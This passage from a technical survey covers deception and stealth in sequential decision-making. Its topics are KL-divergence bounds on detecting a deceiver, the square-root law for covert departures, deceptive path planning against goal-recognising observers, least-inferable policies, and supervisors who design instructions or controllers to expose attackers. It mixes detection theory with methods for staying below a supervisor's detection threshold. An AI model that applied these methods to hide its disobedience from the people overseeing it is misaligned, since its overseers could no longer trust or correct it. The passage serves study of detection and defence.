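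Russo and Proutiere use that upper bound on I because I itself makes the planning problem hard to solve. The bound takes the divergence of each substituted action separately and then averages. In the repeated four-state example it gives 0.05 × ln(10) = 0.115, more than 11 times the true rate of 0.010, because it does not account for the observer's inability to tell an arrival caused by γ from one caused by β. This overestimate does no harm to a deceiver that wants a safe margin. But they also suggest minimising the bound to measure how hard an attack of a given severity is to detect. An observer who took the result for the true minimum rate would expect to detect the attack sooner than is possible.

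### The objection from total evidence

If the evidence rate stays positive, total evidence grows in proportion to time. Khazraei and Pajic raise this objection to the rate definition in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) and conclude that the observer "may" detect the attack after a long enough period. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023), they say that the observer will eventually detect it.

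The stronger wording is right for an ergodic attack. A rate of 0.01 nats per step gives total evidence of 10 nats after 1,000 steps and 100 nats after 10,000. If the attack is a steady shift in Gaussian noise, the error probabilities of the best test sum to 0.025 after 1,000 steps and to about 10⁻¹² after 10,000. The earlier "may" is correct for attacks in general, because the coin-tossing attacker's total evidence also grows forever, yet no observer can detect the attacker in the half of its runs in which it does nothing.

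Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) also use the alternative definition in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, a study of controllers that rely on camera images and other sensors. They call an attack ε-stealthy if, at every time, no detector's probability of catching it exceeds that detector's false-alarm probability by more than ε. Total variation must therefore stay at or below ε for as long as the system runs.

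The two definitions share a name and a symbol, but for Bai and colleagues ε is a number of nats per step, which can exceed one, while for Khazraei and colleagues it is a difference between two probabilities. Under the first definition, a 0.01-stealthy attack may leave the observer practically certain after 10,000 steps that an attack is under way. Under the second, even the best observer does hardly better than guessing.

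Khazraei and colleagues turn their requirement into a limit on total evidence with the sharper form of the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality. An attack meets the requirement if

total KL ≤ ln[1 / (1 − ε²)].

For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.01 nats for the whole period of operation. Over 1,000 steps, that is 0.00001 nats per step, a thousandth of the rate in the earlier example. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Pinsker's inequality would allow 2ε², or 0.02 nats, and a steady shift in Gaussian noise could produce 0.032 nats before total variation reached 0.1. Even with these looser limits, the permitted rate would be hundreds of times smaller than 0.01 nats per step.

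If both sides know how long the observer will watch, either measure is easy to convert into the other. A deceiver that needs only 50 steps and produces 0.01 nats per step produces 0.5 nats in total, which still guarantees an error sum of at least 0.5. The objection is decisive when operation has no known end, because at any positive rate the total evidence eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Bai and colleagues describe an attacker that wants to stay undetected for as long as possible, and for that attacker a cap on the rate only delays detection.

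The evidence rate also has a weakness at the other extreme, because averaging any finite amount of evidence over an unlimited future gives zero, however conclusive the evidence is. In the original four-state example, with its single choice, the rate is zero whether the deceiver takes γ with probability 0.11 or always takes it, although the total evidence is 0.044 nats in the first case and 2.30 in the second. The easily detected grid-world deceiver also has a rate of zero if it copies the reference policy after reaching its target.

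Russo and Proutiere partly avoid this by planning with a discounted average, which gives more weight to early steps and approaches the long-run rate as the discount disappears. In their stock-control simulation, the attacks in one family all had a long-run rate of about 0.56, but the victim's losses differed. They attribute this to differences in the attacks' early behavior, which the long-run rate does not reflect.

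### Bounded evidence with unbounded damage

When the observer sees the states, a deceiver that wants its total evidence to stay finite must eventually return to copying the reference policy. Khazraei and Pajic (2023) prove that this does not hold when the deceiver controls the observer's sensors. They consider systems that are unstable on their own but stable under their controller, as some aircraft are. A deceiver with perfect knowledge of such a system can make the sensor readings describe a fictitious trajectory that converges exponentially to the ordinary one, while the real system moves as far from the ordinary trajectory as the deceiver likes.

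Because the fictitious trajectory converges, the evidence from each step has an upper bound that is a fixed fraction of the previous step's bound. If the first step produces at most 0.001 nats and the bound shrinks by 10 per cent each time, the total cannot exceed 0.01 nats, however long the attack lasts. The attacker can make the total as small as it likes by starting with a smaller falsification, but the damage then takes longer to occur. The argument holds only if there is some noise in the system or the sensors. Without noise, the observer could in principle detect even the smallest false reading.

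Different assumptions about the sensors explain why this seems to contradict the finding by Bai and colleagues that a perfectly hidden attacker does no damage. Their attacker alters the commands but leaves the sensors alone, so the readings still reflect what the machine does. Khazraei and Pajic let the attacker rewrite the readings. A small total divergence therefore limits the damage only if the observer's record still depends on the true state.

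### The square-root law

A cap on total evidence does not force the deceiver to stop altogether as the horizon grows. Suppose the deceiver changes the probability of each outcome x from R(x) to R(x) + d(x). The changes sum to zero, so the terms proportional to d cancel in the KL divergence, and what remains is approximately

KL ≈ Σ d(x)² / [2R(x)].

Halving every change therefore cuts the evidence to a quarter. In the repeated four-state example, a deceiver that takes γ in a small share g of the steps produces about 4.5g² nats per step. Over n steps with a cap of K nats in total, g can be at most √(K / 4.5n), and the expected number of times the deceiver takes γ is at most √(Kn / 4.5). That number grows with the square root of the horizon. If the cap applies to the rate instead, it grows in proportion to the horizon:

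| Steps | Times taking γ, rate capped at 0.01 | Times taking γ, total capped at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.7 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 15 |

Under the total cap, a run a hundred times longer lets the deceiver take γ in ten times as many steps, but the share of steps in which it does so falls to a tenth. Concentrating the departures in part of the run would not help in this example, because the evidence depends on the sum of the squared shares, which is smallest for a given total when the shares are equal.

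The same relation holds for the continuous systems in the 2025 paper by Patil and colleagues, where the attacker adds a bias to the natural disturbance. They show that the KL divergence is half the expected integral of the squared bias over time. A constant bias a over a period T produces a²T/2 nats, so if the divergence is limited to K nats, the accumulated bias aT can be at most √(2KT).

Bai and colleagues' bound on damage is also roughly proportional to √ε when ε is small, with u close to 2√ε. If their attacker reduces its rate from 0.01 to 0.00001 to satisfy the stricter definition over 1,000 steps, the permitted increase in the variance of the prediction errors falls from 21 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, a factor of 34. The stricter definition still constrains the attacker considerably, but much less than the thousandfold reduction in the rate suggests.

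The law requires that an obedient agent could make the same departures by chance. If γ led to a state that an obedient agent never reaches, a single use would prove disobedience. A total-variation cap of 0.1 would then let the deceiver use γ in at most one run in ten, regardless of run length. Plans based on Russo and Proutiere's upper bound, which is proportional to g rather than g², do not follow the law either. Under that bound, a total cap of 0.01 nats would allow the deceiver to take γ only 0.004 times on average over any horizon.

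The deceiver must also know the horizon to choose g, because any fixed share, however small, eventually exceeds the cap. If the deceiver does not know when observation will end, its departures must shrink fast enough that the sum of their squares stays finite.

Patil and colleagues point out that in continuous time, an attacker who changes the intensity of the disturbance, rather than its average, is detectable with certainty over any period, however small the change. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, a 1 per cent increase in its variance produces about 0.000025 nats of evidence per reading. That amounts to 0.025 nats after 1,000 readings and 25 nats after a million, and a fast enough sensor could take the million readings in the same period as the thousand. By contrast, evidence of a constant bias in the disturbance depends on the length of the period. An evidence rate per step is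 therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long a step lasts.

### Corrections for short horizons

Patil and colleagues (2025) write the error exponent as D·T plus a term of order √T, where T is the length of operation. D has to be the evidence rate in this formula, but it is the total evidence in the paper's inequalities for finite horizons.

The second term comes from chance variation in the evidence. Consider n attacked steps with independent contributions, each with mean D and variance V. The log-likelihood ratio then has a mean of nD and a standard deviation of √(nV). To miss no more than 5 per cent of attacks, the observer must set the threshold about 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The exponent of the false-alarm probability is then approximately

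nD − 1.645 √(nV).

Over a long enough period nD dominates, which is why the Chernoff-Stein lemma can ignore the other term. At 1,000 steps that term still matters. For a steady Gaussian shift with D = 0.01, the variance V is 0.02, and the two terms are 10 and 7.4. Even smaller terms matter at this length, so it is best to calculate the false-alarm probability directly, which gives 0.0023, about 50 times exp(−10). At 10,000 steps the two terms are 100 and 23.

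This correction helps the deceiver, unlike the correction to the delay formula, which helped the observer. In both cases, the long-run rate gives the wrong answer for time horizons within which a supervisor might well have to decide.

Two deceivers with the same total evidence can also differ in how easy they are to detect. Suppose one shifts every reading slightly, as above. The other makes a rare event, which normally happens about once in 4,090 steps, 20 times as frequent and changes nothing else. Each produces 10 nats of evidence over 1,000 steps. The observer can test for the second by raising the alarm if the event happens at least twice, which gives a miss probability of 4.4 per cent and a false-alarm probability of 2.5 per cent. At the same miss probability, the best test against the first has a false-alarm probability of only 0.3 per cent.

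KL divergence is the same for these two deceivers because it leaves out the variance. Patil and colleagues doubt that KL divergence suits finite horizons. They consider a better measure critical for applications such as detecting anomalies as fast as possible, where the observer cannot wait for the averages to converge.

### Testing hypotheses without being noticed

Some agents depart from expected behaviour to learn something. A radar operator, for example, may want to identify an object without revealing that the radar is on. Chang and Bloch (2023), in *Covert Online Decision Making*, study how quickly an agent can learn under a cap on total evidence.

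At each step the agent chooses either a probing action or a null action that reveals nothing. It sees one noisy result of its choice and an adversary sees another. The adversary knows what its observations would look like if the agent were idle and tries to work out whether the agent is active. Chang and Bloch require the total KL divergence between the adversary's observations when the agent is active and when it is idle to stay below a limit η as the time budget n grows. With η = 0.01, the form of Pinsker's inequality they use implies that the adversary's two error probabilities sum to at least 0.9. The usual form raises this to 0.93.

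In the first problem, the agent knows how every action behaves under each of several hypotheses but not which hypothesis is true, so it must meet the evidence cap under all of them while it finds out. In the second problem, a stochastic bandit, each action yields a random reward from an unknown distribution, and the agent must identify the action with the highest average reward. The agent still knows how its actions appear to the adversary, because otherwise it could not calculate how much evidence it was producing.

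In both problems, the probability that the agent reaches the wrong conclusion shrinks exponentially with √n, whereas without the covertness requirement it could shrink exponentially with n. The difference comes from the square-root law, which lets the agent probe only about √n times in n steps. If each probe reduces the error probability by a roughly constant factor, the exponent must be proportional to √n. Suppose a covert agent's error probability is exp(−10) after 10,000 steps. To reach exp(−20), it needs 40,000 steps, four times as many. An agent that could probe freely would need only twice as many steps to double its exponent.

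The agent decides when to stop as results come in. The probability that it needs more than n steps must tend to zero as n increases. Earlier work fixed the number of observations in advance. Chang and Bloch study the sequential version because being able to stop early generally allows a better exponent. They prove upper and lower bounds on the exponent, and the bounds match for certain general classes of strategies.

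After stopping, the agent takes only null actions, so an adversary who keeps watching gains no further evidence. A CUSUM detector that knew the agent's strategy would do little better. The expected log-likelihood ratio over the agent's whole active period is at most 0.01 nats, compared with a threshold of 4.7 in the earlier example, so almost any alarm would occur by chance.

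## The view that concealment should target a model of the observer

A delivery drone may need to hide its destination from people who want to intercept it. They never gave the drone any instructions, so it has no reference policy to imitate. They already know it is making a delivery and want to learn the address. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) studies agents in this position. A bound on how well an observer can tell disobedience from obedience does not help such an agent, because every destination the observer considers would be innocent.

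Real observers are also much weaker than the informed observer of the earlier guarantees. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed 69 people parts of an agent's path on a map and asked them to guess its destination, after warning them that it might try to hide it. The participants did worse than a simple algorithm even when the agent took the most direct route, and after a quarter of the path their accuracy was close to chance. A deceiver that plans against the best possible test gives up part of its task to guard against an analysis that these observers would never carry out. A deceiver might also succeed against an observer with a known weakness where total evidence offers no useful guarantee, as when the deceiver's aim has little to do with its instructions.

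Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* defines the problem as minimising the probability that an observer identifies the destination before the agent reaches it. That probability depends on how the observer makes inferences, so the deceiver plans against a model of the observer.

### Rewarding the deceiver for the observer's mistakes

Ornik and Topcu give the deceiver a belief-induced reward, which depends on what the observer believes as well as on the deceiver's state and action. In their main example, a robber moves on a grid with three banks. The police know that one bank is the target but not which one. Each step at the target gives the robber a reward of 10 if the police suspect another bank and −10 if they suspect the right one. Steps elsewhere give no reward.

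At each step, the police keep their current belief with probability 0.9. Otherwise they switch their belief to a bank that the robber has just approached or is occupying, choosing at random if there are several and keeping their belief if there are none. Because this rule uses only the current belief and the latest move, the planner can treat each combination of position and belief as one state of a larger MDP and solve it with standard methods. Solving the larger MDP can take a lot of computation. In a second example, where the observer tries to work out the position of a camouflaged agent, a grid of 25 squares produces 625 combined states.

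A robber that goes straight to the target bank and stays there averages −10 per step in the long run, the worst possible result, because the police eventually identify the target and don't change their minds. The optimal robber averages about 3.9 per step. It stays at the target until the police suspect that bank, then leaves, feigns interest in another, and returns once they have changed their minds.

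Ornik and Topcu's method guarantees the highest expected reward against police who follow exactly this rule and whose current belief the robber can see, but it does not guarantee that the police stay ignorant. Under the rule, a visit to the target lasts about ten steps. The robber earns 10 on each of the first nine and loses 10 on the last, for a total of about 80. An average reward of 3.9 per step therefore implies a visit roughly every 20 steps. In a run of 2,000 steps, the police identify the target about 100 times and lose track of it each time. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that an observer without memory is easy to trick.

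### Inferring a goal from the cost of a path

The police in this example react only to the latest move. Cost-based goal recognition instead compares the agent's path with the cheapest route to each possible goal, on the assumption that agents seldom waste effort. For each goal, the observer adds the cost of the path so far to the lowest cost of completing the journey, then subtracts the lowest cost of the whole journey from the start. The result is the extra cost that the agent would have incurred if that were its goal. The observer gives goal G the weight

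P(G) exp(−extra cost / α),

and divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to obtain probabilities. P(G) is the probability that the observer gave the goal beforehand, and α describes how much inefficiency the observer expects.

The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels. If C_G(s) is the lowest cost of reaching G from the current state s, the observer's belief is

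P(G | path) = P(G) exp{[C_G(start) − C_G(s)] / α} / (sum of the same expression over all goals).

The difference in square brackets is the progress that the agent has made towards G.

Savas and colleagues replace the lowest cost with a softened minimum, which also takes account of higher-cost routes. Liu and colleagues add up how much worse each of the agent's actions was than the best action for the goal. If moves are deterministic and future costs are not discounted, this gives the formula above with α = 1. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) still uses the softened version. Both 2021 papers contain a slip in the printed formula. Savas and colleagues omit the division by α that their definition of the expected policy requires. Liu and colleagues multiply by the prior only after dividing by the sum, so their probabilities do not add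 up to one.

Suppose the true goal, A, lies nine squares west and one north of the start, and a decoy, B, lies nine squares east and one north. Each move costs 1, and the observer initially considers the goals equally likely. The agent walks three squares east and one north, then turns round and walks six squares west:

| Position | Moves left to A | Moves left to B | Belief in A, α = 2 | Belief in A, α = 20 |
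|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| After 4 moves | 12 | 6 | 5% | 43% |
| After 10 moves | 6 | 12 | 95% | 57% |

An agent that headed straight for A could reach the last position in four moves, and the observer's belief in A would also be 95 per cent, so the detour does not affect the belief at that point. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, prove that the beliefs from this technique depend only on where the agent started and where it is now.

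A planner can therefore calculate the observer's belief at every state in advance. Savas and colleagues give each state a cost that is low when a decoy looks more likely than the true goal or, in another version, when all the goals look equally likely. They minimise the expected total cost among policies that reach the true goal with the highest possible probability. This total is linear in the expected residence times, so a linear program finds the global optimum. Liu and colleagues' agent chooses one action at a time. In their ambiguity model, it takes the action that leaves the observer's belief most evenly spread, out of those that make progress towards its true goal. This does not guarantee the best result over the whole path.

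Savas and colleagues guarantee an optimal policy when the agent knows the observer's prior, cost function and α. The guarantee does not limit the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal. In their case study on the streets of Manhattan, an agent that had to arrive within 30 minutes with probability 0.8 took a shortest route, which hid nothing, while an agent with 40 minutes headed for the decoy first. Both policies are optimal for their deadlines.

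The model is also less accurate in a random environment. The formula uses only the state the agent has reached, so progress made by luck counts as a sign of intention. Savas and colleagues present it as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on the agent's behavior.

Their studies with human observers give some support to the model. In the first, with 320 participants, people guessed the wrong goal ten times as often when they saw part of the planned path as when they saw part of the shortest path. In the second, with 240 participants and four possible goals, the planned path misled more people than a path chosen by the rule of visiting the decoy nearest the true goal. The planned path did not differ significantly from one found by local search in how often people guessed wrongly or how confident they were. People evidently reason enough like the model for it to be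 useful on a simple map in a single encounter.

The results for the ambiguity model are weaker. When Liu and colleagues tested it against a goal-recognition algorithm, the algorithm still assigned the true goal a probability 0.16 higher on average than the most likely decoy, compared with 0.24 higher for an honest agent. On maps with three goals, people who had seen three quarters of the path identified the true goal more often for the ambiguous agent than for the honest one. The difference was less than 3 per cent, and the researchers attribute it mostly to noise.

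Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the agent knows the observer model, because the belief that the agent tries to spread evenly comes from the goal-recognition formula. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also classifies the method this way. Liu and colleagues, however, present it as having no explicit model of the observer. They object that maximising a belief-induced reward is optimal only if the deceiver's model matches the real observer, which they consider unlikely.

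An observer that uses a different formula may draw different conclusions from the same path. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, propose an observer that adjusts its confidence when an agent takes an unexpectedly inefficient route. That observer would gain information from seeing an agent take ten moves when four would have been enough. The guarantee also does not cover observers who know the obfuscation method or retrain on earlier paths.

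### Making a policy hard to estimate

Some observers want to learn an agent's habits, such as which way it usually turns at a junction. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, consider an observer who watches the agent's moves from certain states to estimate the probability of each next state. The natural way to do this is to count how often each next state follows.

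They measure what the observer can learn with Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can identify an unknown quantity. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, the variance of any unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average, is at least the reciprocal of the Fisher information. One observation of an event with probability p carries information 1/[p(1 − p)] about p. This is lowest when p is one half and grows without limit as p approaches zero or one. Karabag and colleagues combine the probabilities of all the next states q into the transition information of a state s:

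ι(s) = 1 / Σ P(q|s) [1 − P(q|s)].

With two possible next states, ι is 2 if they are equally likely and 5.6 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the next state is certain, ι is infinite, because one observation is enough to estimate the probabilities exactly. Under the first view, by contrast, an agent with a deterministic reference policy hides best by following it.

The expected total information is the sum of x(w)ι(w) over the observed states w, where x(w) is the expected number of visits to w and ι(w) is the information each visit reveals. The deceiver minimises this sum while reaching its target with a required probability. As in the researchers' later work on reference policies, the problem is convex in the expected residence times. The solution balances the information per observation against the number of observations. On an 11-by-11 grid, policies that made the whole path as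 unpredictable as possible caused the deceiver to wander so much that the observer could estimate the individual probabilities from the extra data.

Karabag and colleagues relate this measure to the observer's mean squared error. For each observed state,

error at w ≥ Pr(agent reaches w)² / [x(w) ι(w)].

In MDPs where the agent reaches every observed state with probability one under every stationary policy, the total error is at least m² divided by the expected total information, where m is the number of observed states. Minimising the information therefore maximises this lower bound.

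The relation fails outside that class. Suppose an agent visits the only observed state in one episode out of ten, once each time, and two next states are equally likely. The expected total information is 0.2, and its reciprocal is 5, although the squared error between two probability distributions cannot exceed 2. Including the probability of reaching the state lowers the bound to 0.05.

Even within the class, less information does not always mean more error. Suppose there are two observed states, each with two equally likely next states. A policy that on average visits one state once and the other nine times has a total information of 20, and its bounds on the two errors add up to 0.56. A policy that visits each state four times has a total information of 16, but its bounds add up to only 0.25. The method ranks the second policy higher, even though its guaranteed error is less than half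 as large. Karabag and colleagues accept total information as a proxy because the Cramér-Rao bound is not a convex or concave function of the residence times.

The guarantee is a lower bound on the error of unbiased estimates. It holds only if the deceiver knows which states the observer watches and follows a stationary policy at those states, and the observer has no side information beyond the observed transitions. The restriction to unbiased estimates is severe, because the least inferable policy often makes the next states equally likely, and an observer who assumed even odds without looking at any data could then be exactly right. Karabag and colleagues also note that the observed frequencies are not necessarily unbiased, because the transitions along a path are not independent, so the theorem may not cover an observer who simply counts transitions.

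The agent may also hide the wrong information. In a simulation with four regions connected by bridges, the least inferable policy varied the agent's individual steps but always left a region by the same bridge, which is all an observer would need to know to plan an ambush. Adding a penalty for predictable exits made the agent vary its bridges, but it also raised the expected total information about individual steps from 152 to 180.

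### When the deceiver does not know what the observer believes

An observer who expects deception has good reason to keep its beliefs and methods secret. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) describes earlier work as one-sided optimisation in which the deceiver knows how the observer makes inferences, and raises the question of how the deceiver should plan without that knowledge. Ornik and Topcu had already addressed part of this problem. They distinguish cases where the deceiver doesn't know what the observer believes, how those beliefs change, or how they affect the reward.

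If the robber cannot see what the police believe, part of the enlarged state is hidden. The robber can still assign a probability to each possible initial belief and revise these probabilities with the update rule after every move. It then chooses the policy with the highest reward averaged over the possible beliefs. If it knows the initial belief and the updates involve no chance, it can work out every later belief and do as well as if it could see them. But Ornik and Topcu point out that if its initial probabilities are wrong, the policy that is optimal under them may earn little.

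Suppose the robber has time for only one step at the target and is 90 per cent sure that the police suspect another bank. The visit has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the optimal policy is to go. If the police do suspect the target, the robber's reward is −10, whereas it would have been 0 had he stayed away.

What remains guaranteed is the average reward over the beliefs that the deceiver considered possible, weighted by its own probabilities. This limits how badly it can do against any one of them. Let V be the planned average, M the largest possible reward, and q the probability that the deceiver gave to the observer's actual belief. The expected reward against that belief is then at least

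[V − (1 − q)M] / q.

In the example, V is 8, M is 10 and q is 0.1, so the bound is −10, exactly what the robber receives. If the deceiver assigned zero probability to the actual belief, the plan has no guarantee against it.

The observer determines how long a wrong starting assumption does harm. In the grid example, the police soon drop their initial belief. Each time the robber approaches a bank or stays at one, they have a 10 per cent chance of replacing their current belief, so after 22 such steps the probability that they still hold the initial one is only about 10 per cent. The robber's lasting difficulty is that it cannot see when the police change their minds.

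In cost-based goal recognition, by contrast, the prior affects every later belief. In the example with goals A and B and α = 2, the first four moves multiply the odds of B over A by 20. A deceiver that assumes equal priors concludes that the observer is now 95 per cent sure of B. But if a tip-off had made the observer 98 per cent sure of A beforehand, the observer would still be 71 per cent sure of A after those moves.

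Ornik and Topcu's simulated robber did worse when it could not see the police's beliefs than when it could, though still much better than a robber that went straight to the target. The simulation does not show how much of this drop in performance was unavoidable, because it used an approximation to the optimal policy. The robber also ignored useful information from its rewards at the target, where a loss of 10 means that the police suspect it and a gain of 10 means that they do not.

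A deceiver that is uncertain of the observer's update rule can consider a set of possible rules and maximise its expected reward in the worst case. This guarantees a minimum expected reward even if the observer switches rules at every step, as long as each rule belongs to the set. A robber that knew only that the police reconsidered their belief with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 averaged a reward of about 3.5 per step when the true probability was 0.1, compared with 3.9 for a robber that knew it exactly. Planning for 0.1 alone lowered the reward only slightly when the true probability was close to 0.1, but could lower it significantly when the two differed by more than 0.1.

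In these tests, the robber could still see what the police believed. The tests varied only how often the police reconsidered, not what they looked for. For goal recognition, Savas and colleagues leave to future work the corresponding question of how sensitive their deceptive policies are to errors in the observer model.

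## The view that concealment must be judged by the observer's best reply

An observer who suspects deception can change the instructions, act on the system during the run, or observe something else, as well as draw better inferences. The bounds on error rates hold for every test, but they assume that the reference policy and the record are fixed. If the observer changes either one, the divergence that the deceiver calculated no longer applies. Researchers who take this view therefore treat the observer as a second player and judge concealment by how much of it remains after that player's best reply.

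### Choosing instructions that expose deception

In Karabag and colleagues' design problem, the supervisor first picks a reference policy, and the deceiver replies with the policy that completes its own task with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy. The supervisor tries to make that smallest divergence as large as possible while still completing its own task with a required probability, so it must know the deceiver's task.

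In the four-state example, suppose the supervisor wants the agent to end in one of the two ordinary states with probability at least 0.9, and the deceiver wants to reach s3 with probability at least 0.1. If the reference policy is always to take β, the deceiver can achieve its goal by following that policy, with zero divergence. If the reference policy is always to take α, every policy that reaches s3 has infinite divergence. Both reference policies complete the supervisor's task, so the supervisor can gain this protection without compromising the task.

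The jump from zero to infinity exaggerates what the supervisor gains. Mixtures of the two reference policies show this:

| Share of β in the reference policy | Obedient agent reaches s3 | Deceiver's smallest KL divergence | Error sum of best test, one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.901 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.90 |

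In the last row, as in the earlier variation on this example, nine in ten deceptive episodes still look innocent. The real gain is that the observer can now detect the deceiver whenever it succeeds. A reference policy that takes β once in a hundred episodes gives almost the same protection, with one false alarm per thousand honest episodes, yet it ranks infinitely lower under the KL criterion.

How well the choice of α works also depends on how well the supervisor knows the deceiver's aim. A deceiver that wanted to reach the ordinary state α leads to would now succeed in every episode by obeying.

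### Why the best reference policy is hard to find

The deceiver looks for the lowest point of a convex function, but the supervisor looks for a highest point, and a convex function can have several separate peaks at the edges of its range. Karabag and colleagues demonstrate this with a process in which the agent moves once and must reach q1 or q2 with certainty. Only γ achieves that, so the deceiver has no choice:

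| Action | Probability of q1 | Probability of q2 | Probability of third state | Divergence if the reference policy takes this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| β | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| γ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

An equal mixture of α and β gives a divergence of 1.20, less than either action alone. A search that starts near β and accepts only improvements therefore stops at 1.22 and never reaches 1.30. Changing variables does not help, because any continuous one-to-one change preserves both peaks.

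Karabag and colleagues offer two practical methods. The first, the alternating direction method of multipliers, splits the problem into a smaller one for each state and repeatedly reconciles the solutions. These smaller problems are also nonconvex, and the researchers know of no guarantee that the method converges. In their test, the reference policy sometimes improved against the current iteration's deceptive policy while getting worse against the best deceptive policy. A supervisor that tunes its instructions to one particular deceiver can likewise end up doing worse against the best one.

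The second method replaces the problem with a linear program that minimises the probability that an obedient agent completes the deceiver's task by accident. If that probability can be zero, as with α in the four-state example, the solution is optimal. In the three-action process the method picks β, because β leads to q1 or q2 with probability 0.30, compared with 0.40 for α. But α is better, because the deceiver cannot avoid landing in q2 with probability 0.60, and an agent that takes α seldom lands there. If α's probability of leading to q2 fell toward zero, its divergence would grow without limit, but the linear program would still choose β.

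The researchers tested both methods on a 4-by-4 grid where 30 per cent of moves do not go as intended. The supervisor's task succeeds under any policy, and the deceiver wants to reach one of the red cells with probability 0.3. Both methods gave a divergence of 0.150. This figure is reliable because the deceiver's convex program gives the exact divergence of the best reply to a given reference policy. The agreement between the methods does not prove that 0.150 is the maximum, however, since neither gives an upper limit.

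A divergence of 0.150 gives the supervisor little protection. By Pinsker's inequality, the error sum for one episode is at least 0.73. For the divergence to be this low, an obedient agent must reach a red cell by accident in at least about 10 per cent of episodes. The supervisor can steer the agent away from the red cells, but because some moves are random, a deceiver can still pass off a visit as an accident.

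### A controller that acts against the attack

A supervisor that controls the system can also reply while the attack is under way. Patil and colleagues study this in their 2025 paper as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker adds a bias to the natural disturbance, and the controller chooses its inputs from the state of the system. The attacker maximises, and the controller minimises,

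expected cost − λ × KL(attack ‖ normal operation).

Both players know λ, the attacker's weight on stealth.

For any fixed controller, the most that the attacker can achieve is

λ log E[exp(cost / λ)],

where the expectation runs over normal operation, without an attack. The controller can therefore find its best policy without simulating an attacker at all. It minimises this expression, which gives expensive runs more weight than a plain average does. Control theorists know the problem as risk-sensitive control.

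A stealthy attacker works by making naturally occurring bad runs more frequent. Suppose a crash costs 1 and happens in 1 per cent of normal runs. If λ is 1, the best attack raises the crash probability to 2.7 per cent and produces about 0.01 nats of divergence. If λ is 0.1, it raises the probability to 99.6 per cent and produces 4.6 nats. If the controller steers more widely round the hazard, so that crashes happen naturally only once in 100,000 runs, the best attack at λ = 0.1 raises the crash probability to only 18 per cent.

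If the cost is quadratic in the control input, the game is also equivalent to nonlinear H-infinity control, which limits the harm from a worst-case disturbance. To compute the solution from simulated runs, Patil and colleagues also require that control cost be lower in the directions where noise is stronger, in a fixed proportion ξ, and that λ be larger than ξ. At the solution, the attacker's bias cancels a fraction ξ/λ of the controller's correction. As λ falls towards ξ, the bias cancels nearly all of the correction and the method breaks down.

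They test the approach on two simulated vehicles, with 100 sample runs in each condition. A unicycle has to reach a target without entering an unsafe region, and a car has to cross a finish line without leaving the road. Noise and the attack both disturb the acceleration and steering. Without an attack, neither vehicle crashed. When the controller did not expect an attack, the vehicles crashed in some runs, and in more runs when the attacker cared less about stealth. A controller that planned for the attack avoided the crashes.

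The result is encouraging, but the test conditions were mild. With the published settings, the attacker in the final test cancels 10 per cent of the unicycle controller's correction and 1.3 per cent of the car controller's. A hundred runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3 per cent. The simulations do not run the cautious controller without an attacker, so they do not show how much the caution degrades performance in normal operation.

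The assumption that both players know λ is demanding, because λ describes the attacker's preferences, which the attacker has no reason to disclose. In the crash example, the risk calculated with λ = 1 is small, but an attacker with λ = 0.1 would make a crash almost certain. Part of the guarantee still holds if the assumed λ is wrong. Let V be the value of the risk-sensitive expression for the chosen controller and the assumed λ. Any attack that produces K nats then has an expected cost of at most V + λK, whatever the attacker's preferences. In the example, V is 0.017 for λ = 1, so an attack that produces 0.01 nats has an expected cost of at most 0.027. For an attack that produces 4.6 nats, the limit is about 4.6, which is useless because the cost of a run never exceeds 1.

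The bound also holds when the attacker does not aim to cause damage. The operator of the battery-saving drone, for example, gains nothing from the client's losses. If the client treated the operator as an opponent in a zero-sum game, the limit on its losses would still be valid, but the client would spend resources guarding against an attack that nobody intends.

### Observers who block the route

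In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, the observer can place an obstacle in the agent's way. It chooses from a list of possible places, picking the one it expects to lengthen the agent's journey most, given its current belief about the destination. It forms that belief with the same cost-based formula that Savas and colleagues used for a passive observer.

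The obstacle changes how much the agent gains from deception. In the earlier example, the agent starts midway between goal A in the west and decoy B in the east. Suppose the observer can block either route, adding 12 moves to a journey to A or 8 moves to a journey to B. It blocks the route to A only if it puts the probability that A is the goal above 40 per cent. If the observer expects little inefficiency (α = 2), a single step east lowers this probability from 50 to 27 per cent, which is enough to divert the obstacle and adds two moves to the agent's journey. Walking farther east would lower the probability further without changing the observer's decision. If the observer expects much more inefficiency (α = 20), the agent has to walk five squares east, and the ten extra moves offset most of the 12 it saves by avoiding the obstacle.

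Two proposed objectives build on this idea. One minimises the delay that the observer expects to cause, and the other minimises the delay that the agent would actually experience from the obstacle the observer would choose. For either objective, a linear program finds the globally optimal policy, much as it does for a passive observer. The preparation takes more work, because with four goals and three possible obstacles, the planner must evaluate 12 combinations instead of four.

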